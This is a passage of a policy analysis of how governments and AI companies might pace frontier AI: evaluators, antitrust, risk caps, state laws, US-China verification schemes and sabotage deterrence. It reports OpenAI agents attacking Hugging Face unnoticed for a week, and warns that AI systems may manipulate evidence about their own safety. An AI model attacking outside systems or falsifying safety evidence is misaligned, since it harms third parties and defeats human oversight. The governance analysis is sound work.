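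Evaluators might have traced the Hugging Face attack sooner, though OpenAI's own staff took a week. Evaluators could also give a company the evidence it needs to trust a rival's pause. But Amodei doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the law requires banks to have supervisors, and that banks listen to them for fear of large fines. He thinks evaluators without that backing would resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one.

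The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If so, Accenture has a conflict of interest, because the company it evaluates is also paying it. The government could reduce this conflict by charging all frontier companies a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

More broadly, Karpf charges that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That fits the first step as it stands, but not everything Amodei has proposed. In a passage The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for mandatory testing of models above a computing-power threshold. A government agency or licensed private testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control,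 and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

Authority over model releases doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack came from agents that mostly ran an unreleased model, so pre-release testing alone might not have prevented it.

### The antitrust obstacle

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. They might agree that a model able to attack software on its own must pass certain alignment tests before anyone develops it further. Holland & Knight say the companies could also limit computing power, certain kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

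American competition law makes it risky for competing companies to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements but treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reason, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause has much the same form. Even a court that weighed the benefits might not accept safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

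Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk varies. Under the scheme, if a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. The commitments, notification, checks and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the companies had an agreement.

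These doubts may already limit joint safety work. The International Center for Law & Economics cites OpenAI and Anthropic, which tested each other's models in 2025 but only those already on the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what cooperation the law allows.

Amodei wants a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits, and the heads of three rival companies endorsed versions of it within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

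Without a waiver, each company can still pause by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Companies can probably also fund joint safety research with less legal risk than a joint slowdown would carry, as long as each sets its own timetable. Felstead's cleanest solution for a binding limit is a law that specifies when developers must stop, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. A law would also bind companies that don't want to cooperate. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

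### Limits that depend on capability or risk

The Institute for Progress thinks "pacing" is too vague to be a policy. It proposes an if-then version aimed at automated AI research. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as running existing models for more customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer.

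One advantage is that people don't have to agree on what will happen. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Someone who expects steady progress can accept a threshold that only a sudden acceleration would cross.

Nobody is yet ready to enforce such thresholds. IFP therefore wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. It also wants research on verification and a data centre whose use outsiders can fully check. Cheating could also be hard to prove. A company could classify work on a better coding model as product development even if the model mostly speeds up the company's own research.

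A cap on each company's risk would be more direct. In AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors would limit each company to a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. A company that made its systems safer could go faster under the cap, which would give companies a reason to do safety research.

The total risk still depends on how many companies there are. Three companies that each run a 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe create a 42 per cent chance of one over 18 months, and six would create a 66 per cent chance. If one of the three claimed a monthly risk of 1 per cent but its actual risk was 3 per cent, the chance would rise from 42 to 60 per cent.

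No assessor can measure a risk of 1 per cent a month with any precision, and most of the evidence would come from the company. In its July policy, Anthropic also wants third parties to decide which safety arguments are good enough, though it proposes no numerical cap. It warns that AI systems may by then produce much of the evidence about their own safety and be able to manipulate it. The cap is a good way to state how much risk the public accepts, but assessors would probably have to enforce it through things they can observe, such as computing power, monitoring and test results.

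### What companies have already agreed to

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It also sets no limit on speed, so a company can comply while racing. It may be most useful for making auditors familiar with the companies before a stricter law arrives. A June 2026 executive order, also voluntary, asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott.

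State laws do bind companies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are mainly about transparency, and Anthropic supported all three. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation, including failing to follow the safety framework the developer published, but that is tiny next to the cost of training a frontier model. The company writes the framework, so it can also avoid a violation by promising less. Anthropic keeps the document that SB 53 requires separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California can't necessarily enforce that policy's clauses about competitors.

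Outside audits would make these laws stronger, because a regulator would no longer depend on what the company discloses. The laws still wouldn't limit the speed of development unless a failed audit stopped it.

| Rule | Who checks | What it limits | What a company gains by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Nothing directly | It avoids bad publicity and a loss of trust |
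| Joint agreement on pace | A shared auditor or the companies themselves | Training, computing power or automated research | Progress while its rivals wait |
| Mandatory testing before release | A government agency or licensed testers | Releases | Earlier sales |
| IFP's thresholds | CAISI, once it has the means | Dangerous kinds of automated research | Faster research under another name |
| Safety case with a risk cap | Outside assessors | Risk per company | Permission to go faster than is safe |
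| White House Accord | An auditor and a board committee | Nothing directly | It saves the cost of controls, with no legal penalty |
| State transparency laws | State officials | False or missing disclosure | It hides a problem at the risk of a small fine |

A company gains most by breaking the rules that limit speed, because it gets ahead while its rivals comply, so those rules need the best inspectors and the largest penalties. So far, the companies have agreed to the rules that burden them least.

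### Whether the rules protect the leaders

The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel. Established companies could spend less on training without fear that a more ambitious rival would overtake them, and new companies would struggle to pay for compliance. The article compares Amodei's plan with American railways, which lobbied for published rates so that cartel members could see who was secretly charging less.

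The railway comparison is serious because the openness that lets companies check whether others are keeping to a safety agreement would also help them restrict competition. An independent auditor could reduce this danger by collecting each company's data and telling the others only whether it had complied. The companies wouldn't need to share information about their prices, customers or product plans.

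The worry about small companies is weaker, since Amodei's testing rule applies only above a threshold of computing power. The rule would still affect a new company that tried to reach the frontier, and it could affect open-weight models, which can be useful for defence. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, Claude's safeguards blocked its requests, so the company used GLM, an open-weight Chinese model.

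Karpf adds that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Rules modelled on what Anthropic already does would certainly cost Anthropic less than they would cost its rivals. That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the industry would be safer without them.

### Whether pacing is too weak

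Other critics think pacing allows far too much. Romero mentions people who want to stop the technology entirely, and Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training and that progress "will still seem fast". IFP goes further, saying that paced research might still improve AI much faster than today. Both plans offer very little to people who think the present speed is already too dangerous.

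The reply is that companies and governments might accept a modest limit now and tighten it later, once inspectors have shown that they can enforce it. This is reasonable if dangerous capabilities are several years away, but if they are 6 to 12 months away, as Amodei fears, there may be no time to tighten the limit.

How strict IFP's version would be depends mostly on where the government sets the thresholds. A threshold above what companies can reach in the next few years would change nothing, while one at today's level of automation would immediately stop a large part of their research.

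## Bringing rival states to hold back

American thresholds would bind only American companies. By the earlier estimates, Chinese developers would catch up in 6.5 to 13 months if those companies halted development. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and AI Futures Project wants about ten years. To get that much time without losing its lead, the United States needs China to slow down too.

A small change to the earlier formula shows how large a concession that is. Let k be the share of its independent progress that the follower gives up. If the leader halts and the follower's gains from copying stop at once, then

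allowed delay = L / ((1 − d)(1 − k))

With L at 6.5 months and d at 0.5, the allowed delay is 13 months if China concedes nothing. It is 26 months if China gives up half of its independent progress, and 130 months, almost 11 years, if China gives up 90 per cent. A moderate Chinese slowdown would therefore give Amodei his two years, but a ten-year halt would require China to stop almost completely. (If both countries instead agreed on the same slow speed, the lead would stay constant for as long as the agreement lasted.)

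### What the two countries would do under Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. In the late 2020s, after several alarming new models appear, an American president concludes that nobody can control AI research while the race continues, and proposes joint rules to China. America makes only good decisions in the story, but China is meant to act in its own interest. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the team thinks China might accept. China's leaders have similar fears about AI, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position.

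Neither government has to trust the other, because each can check what the other does:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that the chips go to licensed buyers.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the others. AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5 per cent.
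3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's inspectors make sure that monitoring equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it.
4. Companies publish how they train their models, including their alignment methods. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
5. Both countries apply the same ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use these systems for alignment research.
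6. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the chips that the other has added since it began.

The last step exists because computing power keeps growing during a slowdown. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and takeoff would be faster than if nobody had slowed down. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two remedies. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia while China builds its new ones in Canada. Either country could then destroy the other's new data centres without attacking its rival's territory, though Mongolia and Canada would have to agree to host sites that might be attacked.

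### What inspectors would check

Inspectors have four things to establish:

- Each large use of chips was what the company declared.
- It stayed within the agreed limits.
- Nobody used declared chips for a large undeclared job.
- No large undeclared data centre exists.

Suppose a company declares that it used 10,000 chips for a month to train a translation model. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the calculations to check that they produce the recorded results, and test the finished model for dangerous skills. They could also compare the chips' total capacity with all the declared uses to see whether any chip time is unaccounted for.

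Rival states could use satellite images to find undeclared data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends this as one method among several. The images can show a data centre under construction but not what its chips are calculating.

80,000 Hours estimates that the first set of monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. These sums are small compared with what companies already spend on AI.

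Time is a bigger difficulty because, according to Alexander, the monitoring technology needs another one to two years of development. If Amodei's worst case arrives in 6 to 12 months, the equipment will come too late. Plan A therefore begins with a temporary shutdown, which is easier to check than a limit because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are idle, not work out what each one is calculating. But governments that want this option in 2028 would do well to pay for the monitoring equipment now, whether or not they expect to reach an agreement.

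### How far a secret project could get

The plan assumes that China cheats as much as it can and hides 1.5 per cent of its chips. AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an AI capable of takeoff.

The hidden project is a distant danger only if methods improve slowly. If takeoff needs as much computing power as all of China's chips provide today, researchers with 1.5 per cent of those chips would need methods about 67 times as efficient, or about six doublings. That would take about ten years if efficiency doubled every 20 months, but only four if it doubled every eight months.

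Some readers of Plan A doubt that rival states would hold back. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover and publish a method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. He wants governments to restrict what researchers may publish, as the United States does for military radar. One reply was that Plan A includes measures to slow research on AI methods. Another was that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the work is safe.

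Publishing everything should weaken the race, as in Gan's model, but it also gives ambitious researchers recognition, which may speed them up. Another commenter said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, accepted this point and said that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

Regulators may not be able to slow progress in AI methods much. A critic in the same discussion imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model more pleasant to use, but the model also seems a little smarter. By the time American officials understand why, other companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic quarrel over it. The critic doubts that the plan could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two. This is a serious weakness, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can recognise a dangerous idea.

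### The authors' odds

Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt it or something like it. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. He still recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

The odds are low mostly because of politics. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog points out that a president who really believed in superintelligence might take over the companies instead, which would be easier to explain to voters than a complicated agreement with China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Going first would also slow China a little, but it would shrink the US lead somewhat.

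Arms control gives mixed evidence about how long an agreement would last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years and 72 per cent within 25.

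In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo compares Plan A with the Second World War alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact. But the wartime allies had a common enemy that was already attacking them, while the danger from AI is still mostly a forecast. He also says an AI agreement might be easier to reach than a nuclear one because a country's own AI might turn on it, which its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do.

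### A halt instead of a slowdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, proposes halting AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on governance there, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would have no fixed end date and would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe.

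Under a halt, unlike under Plan A, regulators wouldn't have to decide every year how far to raise a ceiling, and nobody would have to control millions of expert-level AI systems. But researchers would have to study alignment without help from such systems. If that took several decades, the agreement would have to last much longer than Plan A, and the 5 per cent yearly risk of collapse would add up.

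One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement proposes that the United States, its allies and China guard against the agreement's collapse by destroying many of their AI chips, the advanced chip factories, and the machines that print the finest circuits. He thinks rebuilding all this and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the agreement. Chips and factories are also much easier to inspect than ideas.

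One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project would matter more. A hidden site with 100,000 chips is far behind everyone else in Plan A, but might be the most advanced project in a world without new chips. The commenter puts the chance that spies would find such a project above 70 per cent, and expects other countries to bomb it. He also thinks most chips fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that can't replace them.

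A country that destroyed its own chip factories would show that it was serious about the agreement. But only a very frightened government would do that, and its halt would do little to make other governments as frightened. MIRI's proposal is a better guide to what governments might do after a disaster than to what they might accept in 2026.

### Why equal rules are a hard sell

Equal rules affect a leader and a follower very differently. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by offering it American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. An agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage would instead deter Beijing, which would see it as containment.

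Even with better inspection, the two sides would still disagree about who gets what. Plan A offers a partial answer, arguing that if the danger is great enough, both countries gain more from avoiding it than either loses in relative position, and that AI-driven growth would give them a great deal to share. But this persuades only governments that already take the danger seriously. Plan A would also require the leader to give up its whole lead, which most American politicians see as the thing to protect.

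### Paying the follower to hold back

*The IAEA Solution* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, studies a narrower bargain, in which the follower gives up a dangerous line of work and the leader shares other technology in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also supports their access to civilian nuclear technology.

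Stafford and Trager find that such a pact works only when the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. To see why in a simplified case, suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either side. The leader can offer technology that is worth 20 to the follower and doesn't help with the dangerous work. Sharing it would leave the leader 8 worse off.

| Follower's lag | Its chance of winning if it races | Does the follower accept? | Does the leader offer? |
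|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | No, racing is worth 40 | Yes, to avoid a loss of 40 |
| 9 months | 15% | Yes, racing is worth only 15 | Yes, to avoid a loss of 15 |
| 24 months | 2% | Yes, racing is worth only 2 | No, it would pay 8 to avoid a loss of 2 |

A close follower has too good a chance of winning to give it up for an offer worth 20. The leader can't simply offer more, because the most valuable technology would also help the follower in the race, and when the gap is small, a little help might put the follower ahead. A distant follower would accept, but the leader sees no reason to make the offer. In this example, a pact is possible only when the follower's chance of winning is between 8 and 20 per cent.

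Persuading both governments that the danger of disaster is real would widen the range of leads at which a pact is possible. If the follower's racing added a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side would lose 100, the follower would accept a pact if its chance of winning were at most 25 per cent, and the leader would pay for one if that chance were at least 3 per cent.

American policy aims to make the lead as large as possible, which conflicts with this kind of pact. Widening a small lead can make an agreement easier at first, because the follower's chance of winning falls. If the lead keeps growing, the leader no longer sees a reason to offer anything in return for the follower's restraint, even though its own systems may still be dangerous. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead might put the United States inside the range where a pact is possible or beyond it. Nobody can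 say which, because the limits of that range depend on how much each government values winning.

Export controls can widen the American lead, but they can also make it harder to persuade China to hold back, because they keep the United States from offering advanced chips, which are among the things China wants most. A supporter of controls can reply that they are useful in a negotiation because Washington can relax them in return for inspections, but that works only if Washington is willing to relax them. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China. Chips are also risky to offer unless inspectors can check their use, because they help with dangerous research as well as harmless work. Medical software, safety methods or supervised access to finished models would be safer to share.

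Two American analysts' accounts of the current gap between the United States and China fit the model. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks, VOA reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The American lead may therefore be large enough for the United States to talk but too small for China to accept a secondary role.

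### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments that can't agree might still deter each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to dominate the world with AI endangers every other state, whether it succeeds or loses control of its system. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to try. The three call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear stand-off known as mutual assured destruction, and think states are already approaching it.

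A state could begin sabotaging a rival's AI project in secret. Spies would find out what the project is doing, and hackers or employees might then spoil a training run so that the model comes out weaker than expected. If that failed, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from bidding for dominance if the state expects to lose by trying. Suppose success would be worth 100 and the project costs 40. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of noticing the project in time, and a 60 per cent chance of stopping it when they do, it still succeeds 58 per cent of the time. The expected gain is 58 − 40 = 18, so the state goes ahead. If the chances are 90 and 80 per cent, the project succeeds only 28 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 12. Deterrence therefore requires rivals to have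 good intelligence and reliable means of sabotage, and the state to know that they have both.

Researchers at MIRI, RAND and IAPS have criticised the idea on several grounds.

A dangerous AI project is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, because AI improves gradually and a training run for a better chatbot may look much like a bid for dominance. A nervous government could attack an ordinary commercial project, or wait for clearer evidence until it is too late to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain in advance what they would respond to and how, and they suggest inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. These steps would help, but the inspections would need much of the same equipment and cooperation as an agreement between states.

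**Hidden or dispersed projects.** A state could spread its computing over many sites, bury it, or keep back copies of its models. Supporters reply that a serious bid for dominance would need enormous data centres and thousands of staff, and that spies could learn about it from either. This is a good argument that spies would discover a project, but a weaker one that they could track its progress. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would probably take longer to notice that an AI had started improving itself quickly, and in a fast takeoff it might have only a few months.

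A government whose data centre is blown up may escalate by striking other targets, and an attack on a power station could harm many civilians. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose building data centres far from cities and starting with the least violent measures. This lowers the likely death toll but can't guarantee that states will show restraint.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails on timing. A nuclear power can wait until its enemy attacks and then retaliate, because some of its weapons will survive. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, which creates the same pressure to strike early that Katzke and Futerman describe. Supporters say that MAIM describes the situation states are already in, and that governments could build cooperation and inspections on top of it. They may be right that states will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, which is a good reason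 to prepare for such a crisis but does little to justify relying on the threat.

MAIM also does little to slow ordinary progress. Each state can keep advancing as long as it stays below the level that would provoke an attack, so safety researchers gain no extra time. MAIM would mainly benefit a leader that slows down and loses its lead. If that state could still sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, falling behind would be less harmful, which lowers h in the earlier comparison.

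Plan A uses a more limited version of MAIM's threat. The treaty would define violations, and the targets would be new chips in data centres built to be easy to destroy. This is safer than MAIM because both sides accept the arrangement beforehand, but they must first reach an agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The actual talks between the US and China are much less ambitious. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, cited in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

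At their Washington summit later that month, the U.S. and Chinese leaders agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said they would take place by November.

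The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work.

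Besides exchanges on testing, Bessent expects the US and China to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but doesn't explain what these are. Without a published text, the claim is too vague to count as a limit on development. The reports describe a conversation between the leaders, not a working session of the experts who would have to run an incident channel. On the same day, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).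 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

China's official statements support cooperation on safety in general terms. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In 2024, he had agreed with President Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guo said in May that the two countries should promote AI's development and governance. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after the September summit, the foreign ministry said all parties can "discuss in-depth and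 seek consensus" as the technology develops.

None of these statements offers to slow development or mentions letting foreign inspectors into data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries also objected to the US restrictions on remote access to chips, which were announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington hasn't proposed a slowdown either, and Beijing may be more flexible in private, since a country that is behind has little reason to volunteer one before it knows what it would get in return.

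Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. Exchanges about testing could still help both governments understand the danger, and an incident could make them want more cooperation. Until then, an American government planning a slowdown should assume that k is zero.
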